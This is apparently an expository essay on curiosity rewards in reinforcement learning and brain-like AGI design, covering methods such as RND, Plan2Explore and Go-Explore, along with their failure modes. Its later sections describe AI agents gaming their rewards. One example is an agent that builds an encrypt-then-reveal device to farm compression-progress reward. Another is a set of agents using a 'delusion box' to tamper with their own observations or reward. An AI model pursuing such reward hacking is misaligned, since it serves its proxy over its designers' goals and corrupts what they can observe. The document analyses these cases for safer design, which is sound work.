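Their definition is also narrower than the three-part test in one respect. It requires a reward based on prediction, so it excludes an agent that only counts how often it has visited each place. Yet novelty best described people's exploration in both multi-step experiments from Lausanne. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, and the definition closely follows his theory of learning progress.

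| Design | Learned predictions | Updated during interaction | Reward for improvement | Actions follow that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's sketch | Yes | Yes | Depends on the formula | Yes |
| LeCun's 2022 proposal | Yes | Apparently | Optional, and described as novelty | If included |
| LeWorldModel and H-JEPA | Yes | No | No | No |
| Active inference | Yes | Yes | Yes, as expected information gain | Yes |
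| Psi and MicroPsi | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it rewards being right | Yes |
| Typical language model agent | Not as a separate part | Within the conversation | No | No |
| WorldLLM | Yes | Yes | Prediction error worked best | Yes |

The three-part test is stricter about where a drive comes from. A deployed language model normally receives no reward, so any curiosity reward would have to act during training, usually after the model had learned from an enormous amount of human text. A developer could call that reward innate relative to the reinforcement learning that follows, but it isn't innate in Byrnes's sense, which applies to a system that starts from nothing.

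Amayuelas and colleagues also suggest behavioral tests that are useful for any of these designs. To find out whether an agent acts in order to learn, they would offer it actions of similar value for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when they switch off the intrinsic reward. This is essentially the monkeys' choice task, but with an artificial agent, an engineer has the advantage of being able to remove the suspected cause. To test whether learning lasts, they would clear the conversation but keep the agent's stored memory, and then clear both. The agent's predictions should stay accurate when only the conversation is cleared and get worse when the memory is cleared too.

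### A specification sheet

None of the four designs gives enough detail to fill in every line of the sheet below. The example entries are for an imaginary robot that must learn its way around a large building.

| Entry | What the designer has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The quantity, with its exact calculation | 0.9 × disagreement among five world models, scaled from 0 to 1, plus 0.1/√N |
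| Inputs | Every signal the formula reads, and the level of the model it comes from | Predictions from the second level; visits to each room on the robot's map |
| Blind spots | What the model discards, and how to check | Train a small network to recover the positions of doors and the robot's arm from the latent variables |
| Timing | Whether the term scores real events, imagined ones or both | Disagreement during planning; the full reward after each observation |
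| Fixed parts | What learning can't change, and how inputs keep their meaning | Fixed reward code; a frozen network recognises rooms |
| Exchange rate | How much of each other reward the agent will give up for a unit of curiosity | At most 2% of the battery to inspect a new room |
| Randomness | The expected reward after long exposure to something unpredictable | Below 0.01 after 1,000 looks at a screen with changing pictures |
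| Satiation | Whether and when the drive goes quiet | No curiosity reward when the battery is below 20% |
| Memory | What survives a restart | World models, map and visit counts |
| End | The evidence that would justify reducing or removing the term | A copy without it still investigates buildings it has never seen |
| Proof of effect | A test with the term switched on and off | Two equally short routes, one through an unknown corridor |
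| Record | Where the design has run, and how it did without the term | Three simulated buildings, ten agents with the term and ten without |

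## Training an agent with a curiosity reward

A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice. Every visit count would stay at 1, so the robot needs neural networks to estimate how new or informative an image is. The developer then has to decide how strongly this estimate should compete with the task, and for how long. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Choose an estimator, which turns each observation into a number called the bonus.
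2. Scale the bonus so that its size doesn't depend on the environment.
3. Add it to the task reward with a weight.
4. Decide whether the end of an episode also cuts off future bonuses.
5. Reduce the weight as the agent gets better at the task.

### Prediction error in learned features

The obvious way to estimate surprise is to train a network to predict the next camera image and use its error as the bonus. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, point out that an agent with this bonus would keep watching leaves move in the wind, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be. Their method tries to predict only what matters to the agent's own actions:

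1. An encoder network turns each image s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model takes the features of two consecutive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its errors train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the present features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′).
4. The bonus is the squared distance between prediction and result, i = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where η sets the scale.

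Leaves don't help to identify the agent's last action, so the encoder has no reason to represent them.

Pathak and colleagues tested a curiosity reward in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the only other reward was +1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it always learned to find it with the curiosity reward and never did without it. The agent still succeeded when white noise covered 40% of its view, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. From 350 steps away, the agent succeeded in 66% of runs, probably two out of three, since each method was run three times.

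The method should work less well when the agent can control the television with a remote. The picture then helps to identify the agent's last action, so training encourages the encoder to represent the picture.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting the future at all. Their method, RND, uses two networks:

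1. The target network f has random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of meaningless numbers.
2. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has met.
3. The bonus is the predictor's error on the new observation, i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The predictor was trained on familiar observations, so its error is small on those and larger on unfamiliar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor only has to learn the outputs for heads and tails, and a coin soon stops being rewarding. In effect, RND estimates novelty, so a screen with an endless supply of new images could keep rewarding the agent unless the predictor generalizes to them.

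Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it was trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. The bonus also takes little computation.

### Disagreement in a world model

An agent that calculates its bonus after the event learns to go back to places that were new when it last saw them. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, describe an agent called Plan2Explore that looks for places it expects to be informative. It repeats four steps:

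1. Train a world model on all the experience so far.
2. Train five small networks on the same experience. Each predicts the features of the next image from the model's present state and an action.
3. Imagine many sequences of actions in the world model, and train the actor on a bonus equal to the variance of the five predictions.
4. Act in the real environment, and add the results to the data.

For example, suppose five networks predict a single feature of what is behind an unopened door as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The sample variance of these predictions is 0.1. After the networks train on the open door, their predictions might lie between 0.49 and 0.51, with a variance of about 0.00005. If the feature is random, the predictions should still converge on its average, so the bonus disappears in that case too.

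Sekar and colleagues derive this bonus from expected information gain. They assume that the uncertainty due to chance is the same everywhere, which leaves only the spread of the predictions to maximize. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for learning about the average outcome, but not for learning how variable an outcome is.

Plan2Explore was tested on 20 tasks in which it had to make simulated bodies stand, run or balance, using only camera images. It first explored without any task reward, then learned each task inside its world model from the reward function. It did almost as well as Dreamer, the agent it was based on, which had received the task reward all along. A Dreamer agent trained to make a simulated cheetah run forward failed when asked to make it run backward or flip over, but Plan2Explore could do all of these. A version of Plan2Explore that could plan only one step ahead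 did worse.

This estimator suits a brain-like AGI best, because such a system already has a world model. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a similar approach in robotics, in which a robot uses a curiosity signal from its world model to choose views that improve its vision.

### Scaling the bonus and weighting it

Raw prediction errors might be around 0.002 in one environment and 30 in another, and they usually shrink during training. So Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's intrinsic returns (discounted sums of bonuses). They also standardize the images, since a random target network can't adapt to unusually dark or bright ones. But if the running estimate follows recent values closely, the agent divides a shrinking error by a shrinking number, and the bonus may never fade.

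The combined reward is

r = e + βi

where e is the task reward, i the scaled bonus and β its weight. Some researchers write it as r = λi + (1 − λ)e, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) do in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The two forms are equivalent apart from overall scale, and a λ of 0.2 corresponds to a β of 0.25. Burda and colleagues gave the task reward a weight of 2 and the bonus a weight of 1, so their β was 0.5. That number depends on how they scaled both rewards and is not a good default for other systems.

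If β, the weight on the curiosity bonus, is too large, it can keep an agent from a goal it has already found. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, ends the episode and is ten familiar steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, going there is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The agent is in a side room where its Nth step gives a count bonus of 1/√N, which adds β/√N to its reward. Staying one more step delays the goal and lowers its value by 1%, or about 0.009. The agent should leave once β/√N falls below this loss.

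| Weight β | Steps in an ordinary side room | Steps in a room with a screen of endless new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Leaves at once | Leaves at once |
| 0.1 | About 120 | Never leaves |
| 1 | About 12,000 | Never leaves |

Making the bonus's weight, β, ten times larger delays the agent a hundred times longer. β matters much less before the agent has found any task reward, because there is no task reward for the bonus to outweigh. A developer who is unsure what weight to use should therefore start with a small one.

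### What should happen at the end of an episode

Burda and colleagues conclude that an agent's expected curiosity rewards should continue past the end of an episode. They give the example of Alice, who tries a difficult jump in a video game to reach what might be a secret room. She will probably fail and see "game over", but then she loses only the time it takes to replay the beginning. If her future curiosity rewards ended at "game over", she should avoid the jump.

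The task reward, by contrast, should not be counted past the end of a game. If it were, an agent could collect a reward near the start, get itself killed, and repeat this forever. RND therefore trains a separate value function for each kind of reward and adds their outputs. This also lets the developer use a different discount factor for each, and the best results came from 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the curiosity bonus.

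When RND agents explored without any task reward, those whose bonuses continued past "game over" found more rooms than those whose bonuses stopped there. When Burda and colleagues added the task reward, the agents with continuing bonuses still found more rooms but scored about the same as the others.

Designers must also decide whether the agent's memory of what it has seen should reset. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* describes Never Give Up, a game-playing agent that combines novelty over its lifetime with novelty within the current episode. A novelty bonus that resets each episode can keep an agent moving through familiar rooms to reach new ones.

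Alice's reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that might fall down the stairs. If its value function counts curiosity reward past the end of an episode, the robot will treat a fatal accident as a short delay. For a system that can't restart, the developer should make serious damage end both kinds of expected reward.

### Reducing the weight

Most bonuses fade as the agent learns, but not always at the right time. Never Give Up also reduces its bonus during training. The simplest schedule is linear, β(t) = β₀(1 − t/T), where T is the planned length of training. The search by Alet and colleagues found a formula of this general kind without any instruction to look for one. Plan2Explore is an extreme case because it explores using only the bonus, then switches to the task reward.

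A fixed schedule requires the developer to predict how long the agent will need. Adjusting β based on the agent's results is probably safer. For example, the developer could halve β whenever the agent has reached its goal in 90 of the last 100 episodes, and restore it if performance falls. In the side-room example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the delay from about 120 steps to 30.

Separate value functions also help here, because the developer can immediately reduce the weight of the curiosity estimates. With a single value function, old bonuses remain in the agent's estimates until it learns new estimates.

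### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, the main test of these methods was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects keys and treasure in an underground maze. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

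| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bonus for forward prediction error, 2018 | 400 |
| Same learning algorithm without a bonus, 2018 | 2,497 |
| Bonus based on estimated visit counts, 2016 | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND, 2018 | 8,152 |
| Best agents with a curiosity bonus, early 2019 | About 11,500 |
| Go-Explore, using shrunken screen images | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, using a learned policy to return, with game knowledge | 97,728 |
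| Go-Explore, restoring saved states, with game knowledge | 1,731,645 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even with the score removed, it consistently found more than half of the rooms. The comparison with an agent rewarded for forward prediction error is more useful to a designer. That agent had the same scaling and the same two value functions but a different prediction problem, and it scored far below an agent with no curiosity. The game randomly repeated the player's last action a quarter of the time, which unintentionally created a noisy TV. The agent couldn't predict whether one more step near a doorway would take it into the next room, so it spent its time moving back and forth between two rooms.

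The first level has six doors and four keys, each of which can open any one door. To finish the level, the player has to leave two easy doors closed and save keys for the last two. RND rarely did this because the bonus for saving a key was too small to make up for the immediate reward of using it.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) argued that curiosity bonuses have two deeper problems, detachment and derailment. Detachment can happen when an agent between two mazes explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze by chance and finishes that one first. By then it has forgotten the way to the unexplored half of the west maze, and it has already used up the bonuses that could have led it back. Derailment happens because agents usually explore by adding random actions, which make them unlikely to repeat the long, exact sequence of moves needed to return to a promising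 place.

Go-Explore deals with both problems by remembering places and returning to them before it explores:

1. Shrink each screen image to a tiny gray picture (11 × 8 pixels in the first version), and treat images that shrink to the same picture as one place.
2. Keep an archive of every place reached so far, with the best sequence of moves that led there.
3. Choose a place from the archive, preferring promising ones such as those with few visits.
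4. Return to it by restoring the saved state of the game.
5. Take random actions from there, and add any new places to the archive.
6. When the search has found high-scoring sequences, train a network to imitate them in a version of the game with random disturbances.

In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues reported an average of more than 1.7 million points when they also told the program which features mattered, such as the room number and the keys it held. The human record was 1.2 million.

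Go-Explore has no reward for novelty while it searches this way. It prefers rarely visited places because of a fixed rule, like the rule for trying untested moves in AlphaZero's search, so it fails the three-part test for a curiosity drive. One of the hardest exploration problems in the Atari collection can therefore be solved without one. The comparison with RND isn't entirely fair, because Go-Explore could restore saved states and RND couldn't. The version that had to return to those states by playing scored 97,728, still far above any agent with a curiosity bonus at the time, though it also had the extra game knowledge.

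Ecoffet and colleagues found a similar difference with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. They tested an agent with a count bonus that used the same definition of a place as Go-Explore. The agent touched the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, and it found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used.

### Adding a reward for control

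Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested whether empowerment, the measure of an agent's influence over its future that Cannell favors, could correct some of the faults of curiosity. For a single step, empowerment is

max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

where H is uncertainty in bits, s the present state, A the action and S′ the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. The first term is large when the agent can reach many different states, and the second when it can't predict which one an action will lead to. In the middle of an empty grid, four moves lead to four different squares, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are three outcomes and about 1.6 bits. On ice that sends the agent in a random direction whatever it does, empowerment is 0.

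An agent can estimate this without listing every possible future. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a reward from an inverse model like the one in Pathak's method:

i = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and q(a | s, s′) is the probability the inverse model assigns to that action given s and the resulting state s′. If the agent picks one of four moves at random and the result shows which it was, the reward is 0 − (−2), or 2 bits. On the ice, the result gives no information about the move, so the reward is 0. On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment. Belikov also notes that an agent can earn it by staying in a small area with many reachable states.

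Mantiuk and colleagues used a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. Their simpler agent knew its position and counted the outcomes of each action. In runs of 10,000 steps, agents rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but they often slid into the lava while studying the ice. Agents rewarded for empowerment stayed at the start and never died. Adding the two rewards worked better than using either alone. The agent explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it knew the ice was slippery, and discovered more states per death.

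The researchers then used Dreamer, which has to learn its own representation of the world from images. Combining the rewards helped less, and two new problems appeared. Agents seeking novelty explored little, because the world model kept changing its internal codes, which made familiar scenes register as new. A designer using LeCun's architecture would have to expect the same problem. Agents seeking information gain concentrated on walls that moved at random.

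This second result is partly due to the formula. For Dreamer, Mantiuk and colleagues measured how much each image changed the model's beliefs about the present situation, rather than its beliefs about how the world works. A randomly moving wall never stops changing beliefs about the present situation. A reward based on disagreement among several models might have avoided the problem, but they didn't test one. The simpler agent's formula did concern the effects of actions, so its interest in the ice might have faded after more than 10,000 steps.

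### When maximizing a bonus leads to good exploration

Experiments can't easily show whether an agent explored badly because of its reward or because it hadn't learned to maximize that reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) studied agents that maximize their rewards perfectly.

In the main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Play mode runs a display that shows digits and colors when the agent presses buttons, following random rules the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

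Viteri and colleagues call one policy better than another if the first policy's records can be used to imitate the second's as accurately as desired in every possible world, but not the other way round. By this definition, inspecting is a better way to explore than playing. An agent that inspected knows the rules, so it can generate typical display output for itself. An agent that played can't work out what inspection would have revealed, because however long the alarm stays silent, it might still ring later.

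Rewards for surprise and empowerment led the agent to choose play, as did a reward for low counts if the run was long enough. A reward for information gain led it to choose inspection when it discounted future gains or added them up over a fixed number of steps. If it added up its gains over an endless future without discounting, it was indifferent between the two modes, because both eventually provided 2 bits on average.

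Small changes to the reward formula can change which option an agent prefers. Suppose one option reveals four coin tosses at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But some researchers have proposed rewarding the total change in the agent's probabilities. Each toss revealed on its own changes the probabilities of the 16 possible results by a total of 1, so the second option gives a reward of 3. Revealing all four at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 to 0, a total change of 1.875, so an agent with this reward would choose the second option and learn less.

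Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always increases when exploration improves in their sense, provided that:

- the numbers of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite;
- the agent starts by giving every possible world a probability above zero;
- it adds up information over its whole future without discounting.

This result supports using information gain as the main curiosity reward, but a practical agent won't meet all the conditions. Almost every agent discounts future reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, 4 bits that arrive after 50 steps count as about 2.4 bits now, so the agent would choose 3 bits now even if it then never learned the fourth. A neural world model also has no explicit list of possible worlds, and nobody can check that it gives the true one a probability above zero. Finally, the proof concerns the best possible policy, which training may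 not find.

### A mixed bonus with a planner

The information-bottleneck method of 2026 compresses each image into two or four numbers that should still be enough to predict what happens next. Half of its curiosity bonus depends on how rare the current combination of state and action is in the agent's memory, and the other half depends on prediction error. At each step, the agent uses its learned model to compare all 243 possible sequences of five actions, then takes the first action of a promising one.

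The researchers tested the method on Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum above a line by moving only its middle joint. The agent needed 290 steps on average with this method, compared with 576 with a simpler novelty bonus, 933 with Pathak's method and 954 with RND. On MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent needed 1,457 steps with this method, more than the 1,159 it needed with the simpler novelty bonus.

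The figures for the other methods on Acrobot come from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap. The method's own average comes from only four runs. The agent needed 410 steps with the planner and novelty alone, and 485 with the full bonus but no planner, which suggests that planning was at least as important as the bonus. This agrees with the results of Plan2Explore, and a brain-like AGI would have a planner too.

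### Recognizing failures in the logs

The combined reward can rise while the agent is failing, so a developer should log the task reward and the curiosity bonus separately, and log the bonus both before and after scaling. The developer should also log how many places the agent has visited, using a measure that doesn't change during training, such as its position on a map, and regularly test whether the agent can still reach places it reached earlier.

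| Failure | What the logs show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation on noise | The unscaled bonus stays high, but the agent visits no new places and moves among the same few | Use disagreement among models instead of prediction error |
| False novelty | The number of new internal codes rises, but the number of places on the map doesn't | Count places with a frozen network |
| Bonus vanishes too early | The bonus is near zero, the task reward has not appeared, and performance gets worse | Demonstrate the difficult step, or practice it separately |
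| Forgetting and rediscovery | The agent can no longer reach old places; the bonus rises again in areas it had already explored | Store promising places and return to them |
| Endless exploration after success | The task reward levels off or falls, while the bonus continues and episodes get longer | Reduce β |

In *Super Mario Bros.*, Pathak and colleagues saw the curiosity reward vanish too early. They trained an agent on the first level using only this reward. When they ran it on the third level without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more training there with the curiosity reward, it covered only 97. The agent couldn't pass an obstacle and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its behavior deteriorated.

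In that case a larger β wouldn't have helped, since multiplying a bonus of nearly zero changes little. Restoring old bonuses isn't reliable either. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that an agent that has forgotten part of a maze could explore it again, forget another part, and repeat this forever.

Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept exploring by jumping over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. They suggest that such dangerous situations may have stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had met them much less often than safe ones. Someone looking only at the score would notice nothing wrong until the agent made a mistake.

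### From games to a brain-like AGI

The failures are more likely to carry over to a brain-like AGI than the scores are. Agents fixated on noise in a maze, an Atari game and a grid world, with different algorithms each time. This happens because the reward is for an error that learning can't remove, and a more intelligent agent with the same reward would have the same incentive. False novelty could affect any learner that changes its own representations. A curiosity bonus that outweighs the task reward is also a danger, because the agent can then earn more by pursuing the bonus than by doing the task.

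The rankings of methods are much less reliable. RND clearly helped in three of the six games in which Burda and colleagues tested it and made little difference in two. In the sixth, *Pitfall!*, neither RND nor the same algorithm without a bonus found any rewards. The information-bottleneck method won on one task and lost on another. A developer shouldn't choose an estimator for an AGI because it did best in a particular game, or copy the bonus weight that worked there.

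Games also make training unusually easy. Most of the RND experiments used 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play. Byrnes estimates that a baby is awake for 4 million seconds in its first three months, so that much play is about eight times the experience of a three-month-old, all from a single game. The agent could die as often as necessary, and 128 copies could play at once. A robot learning from scratch in the real world has none of these advantages, and it can't restore a saved state as Go-Explore does, but it could remember promising places and plan a route back to them.

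A brain-like AGI of Byrnes's design would also carry what it learned in one place into the next, which most of these agents didn't do. People don't need millions of attempts at *Montezuma's Revenge*, because they already know what keys and ladders are for. Similarly, curiosity early in the AGI's training could keep helping it later. Plan2Explore provides some evidence for this, since one period of exploration prepared it for several tasks, but all of those tasks used the same simulated body in the same surroundings. Nobody has yet shown that a curiosity reward can take a learner from no knowledge to knowledge as general as a child's.

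## Checking what a curious agent would do

The agents that got stuck in mazes and Atari games had few ways to satisfy their curiosity. A more capable agent with the same reward would have many more, including some its designers never considered. It might study something endless and useless, build puzzles for itself, or learn about people by hurting them. Nobody has a brain-like AGI to observe, so arguments about these possibilities rely on thought experiments and idealized mathematics. But a designer can test for each of these behaviors on a small scale.

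### Curiosity without direction

To show that curiosity alone isn't enough, Byrnes imagines an agent that studies clouds forever. He also imagines one that ignores the physical universe and runs the cellular automaton Rule 110 in its head, finding deeper and deeper patterns.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together at every step. A cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbors. It becomes 0 if all three are 0, all three are 1, or only the left neighbor is 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. A row with a single 1 turns into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and after a few hundred steps it contains a tangle of regular and irregular structures. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so an observer will never run out of patterns to look for.

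Whether an agent would get stuck on Rule 110 depends on its reward. An agent that knows the rule and calculates every step is never surprised and has no more information to gain about the rule. It can still find shortcuts, such as a way to predict part of the row a million steps ahead without calculating the steps in between. An agent rewarded for learning progress could get a reward for finding these shortcuts, because they improve its predictions when its computing power is limited. The example is therefore mainly an objection to learning-progress rewards. The clouds are a more general problem, since no two are identical and an agent rewarded for novelty could get a reward for each one.

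Boredom would make the agent change subjects without giving it any reason to prefer people to automata. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, studied whether past success in finding shorter descriptions of some data predicts further success. They proved that the chance of another success falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and confirmed the trend in experiments on three simple computing systems, including Rule 110. An agent that followed this rule of thumb would abandon a pattern when its progress stalled, but it could then try another of Rule 110's infinitely many starting rows.

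Byrnes's remedy is an innate drive to pay attention to people, language and technology, which he lists alongside curiosity. He thinks this drive might be needed only early in training. His evidence is that newborns seem to have something similar, a brainstem mechanism that forces their attention onto faces and speech.

For faces, he cites a 1991 theory by the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson. In the experiments behind it, babies less than an hour old followed a moving schematic face further with their eyes than a scrambled version of it. Morton and Johnson proposed that an inborn mechanism below the cortex turns babies towards faces, and a second one in the cortex then learns what faces look like.

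Later research has mostly supported the finding that newborns prefer faces but disputed the cause. Newborns also prefer more elements in the upper half of a pattern, even in patterns that don't look like faces, so the inborn mechanism may respond to something much simpler than a face. However, the preference for faces disappears when experimenters swap light and dark, which suggests the mechanism is tuned to something like dark eyes on a lighter background. In 2015 Johnson and two colleagues reviewed two decades of evidence and kept the theory with some changes. The evidence that the mechanism lies below the cortex is still mostly indirect.

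This evidence supports Byrnes fairly well, because his remedy doesn't require an inborn concept of a person. A crude detector is enough if it gets the right data to a learner that can learn the rest. As with novelty, the babies' behavior doesn't show that faces are rewarding, but a designer could use a fixed rule for turning the eyes toward faces instead of a drive.

Another way to direct curiosity is to use a language model to pick out what is worth learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe one such framework, OMNI, which relies on what language models have learned from human writing about what people find interesting. They accept that it works in practice but doubt that it will generalize, because a task that teaches a person something may teach an AI nothing. They add that a language model has no special ability to predict what it could itself learn next. These are good objections if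 the AI is meant to explore where human intuition is no guide, but they matter less to a designer whose agent is ignoring people, because a language model can supply the human taste that agent lacks.

To test for a lack of direction, the designer could put the agent in a simulated building with people, tools, a view of the sky and a screen that runs the cellular automaton Rule 110 from a new starting row every day. Until the agent has learned everything easy, the designer should record where it looks and what it uses its computing for, since it could face a person the whole time while simulating the automaton internally. The designer should then test whether the agent can predict what people will do with tools it has seen them use. If it does badly and most of its effort went into the sky or the screen, it needs an attention bias or a task. After adding a bias, the designer should hang up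 a photograph of a face and check whether the agent keeps staring at it, which would mean the bias relies on too crude a detector.

### Puzzles the agent makes for itself

Schmidhuber has long proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress, which means finding shorter descriptions of what it has already observed. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he recommends storing all the agent's data, if possible, and spending some of its computing time on compressing them. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible, so the compressed version can serve as a simplifying explanation. The reward is

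compression progress = bits needed before − bits needed after

for the same stored data. Both figures include the length of the agent's model as well as whatever the model leaves unexplained.

Suppose an agent has stored 10,000 measurements of falling stones at 20 bits each, or 200,000 bits. It then discovers a law of motion that takes 500 bits to write down and leaves 3 bits of error per measurement. The new total is 30,500 bits, so the agent has made 169,500 bits of progress.

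Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in 2009, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) lists as "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor". According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, replied that something else would score much higher. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he says the agent would build a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

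Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the agent has to store all million bits. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace them with "a million 1s, encrypted with this key", which takes about 300 bits if the agent already has a description of the cipher.

| Source | Bits before | Bits after | Progress | Can the agent repeat it? |
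|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of falling stones | 200,000 | 30,500 | 169,500 | No, because it now knows the law |
| Pure noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | No progress to repeat |
| Encrypted 1s, then the key | 1,000,000 | 300 | 999,700 | Yes, with a new key |

The device has to choose the key itself, because an agent that knew the key in advance would have nothing to discover. The trick also requires the agent to have limited computing power, because an agent with unlimited power could try every key and find the million 1s immediately. So rewarding compression progress protects an agent from an ordinary noisy TV, but not from one that later reveals the key to its noise.

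Arbital's general diagnosis is that the programmer thinks of several things an AI might do, sees that the best-scoring one is good, and concludes that the goal is good. But the AI searches a larger set of options, and the highest-scoring one may be worthless or harmful. Penalizing a particular trick often leaves a similar one available. For example, an agent forbidden to use encryption could have a device print the output of a random-number generator and then reveal the seed.

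In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) raises a milder version of the objection, which he credits to Rayhawk: people aren't interested in everything that is interesting under Schmidhuber's definition. He adds that people prefer rewards that don't satisfy them too soon, and that this preference often outweighs their liking for compression progress. If he is right, copying the formula wouldn't reproduce human curiosity even without the encryption trick.

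Schmidhuber's formula compares two descriptions of the same data, so the agent loses nothing when the million unreadable bits first arrive. If arriving data counted against it, the agent would lose 1,000,000 bits when it received the message and gain back 999,700 when it received the key, leaving a net loss of 300 instead of a gain. But then any unfamiliar sight would also count against it, so it would do best in Byrnes's dark room.

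A better change is to reward the agent only when an improvement helps it predict new data. Learning the law of motion would earn reward because the law applies to the next stone, but learning the key would not, because the next message uses a different one. The agent could still invent a new board game every day and get better at predicting positions in it. This learning would be real but pointless, so the designer might also limit how much reward the agent can earn from things it made itself.

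Two replies to Yudkowsky are partly convincing. First, his argument concerns an agent that maximizes only compression progress, whereas Byrnes proposes curiosity as one term among several, for a limited time. Second, almost any simple goal goes wrong if a sufficiently powerful agent pursues it to the limit, so the objection doesn't show that compression progress is a particularly bad goal. But an agent wouldn't need to be very powerful to go wrong in this way, because encrypting a file and decrypting it takes a few lines of code, and AI agents already write code.

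A designer can test a curiosity reward by giving the agent three buttons. One produces an encrypted message followed by its key, another produces noise, and the third runs an experiment that follows a fixed law the agent doesn't know. A sound curiosity reward should lead the agent to the experiment, then away from all three buttons once it has learned the law. The designer should also log how much of the agent's curiosity reward comes from things the agent caused to exist. If that share keeps growing, the agent may have found a source of artificial puzzles that the tests didn't cover.

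### Agents that don't fool themselves

Some formal results, however, make curiosity look unusually hard to corrupt. They concern variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones higher probability, and plans perfectly. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed a variant of AIXI that seeks knowledge instead of reward, so it needs no teacher to define its tasks.

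In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving four such agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. It stands for any shortcut by which a real agent might tamper with its sensors or its reward. The agents would use it differently:

- A reinforcement learning agent has the box show it the maximum reward forever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
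- An agent with a fixed goal has the box show it that it has reached the goal.
- An agent that wants to predict correctly has the box show it something predictable, and so blinds itself to the world.
- An agent that wants knowledge has no lasting use for the box.

The knowledge seeker starts with a list of the environments it might be in and tries to rule out as many as possible. If eight are equally likely and an observation leaves two, the total probability of those remaining falls from 1 to 1/4. When the agent writes its own observations, it already knows what they will be, so they rule out nothing. The box also blocks real observations that might have ruled out some environments.

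Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI, but their argument depends on strong assumptions. Their agents have unlimited computing power and live in a deterministic environment that is among those the agents consider possible. The argument about the knowledge seeker also concerns a version that already knows its environment when it chooses what to do. They expect that a version that has to learn about its environment would behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They present their case as "statements" and "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

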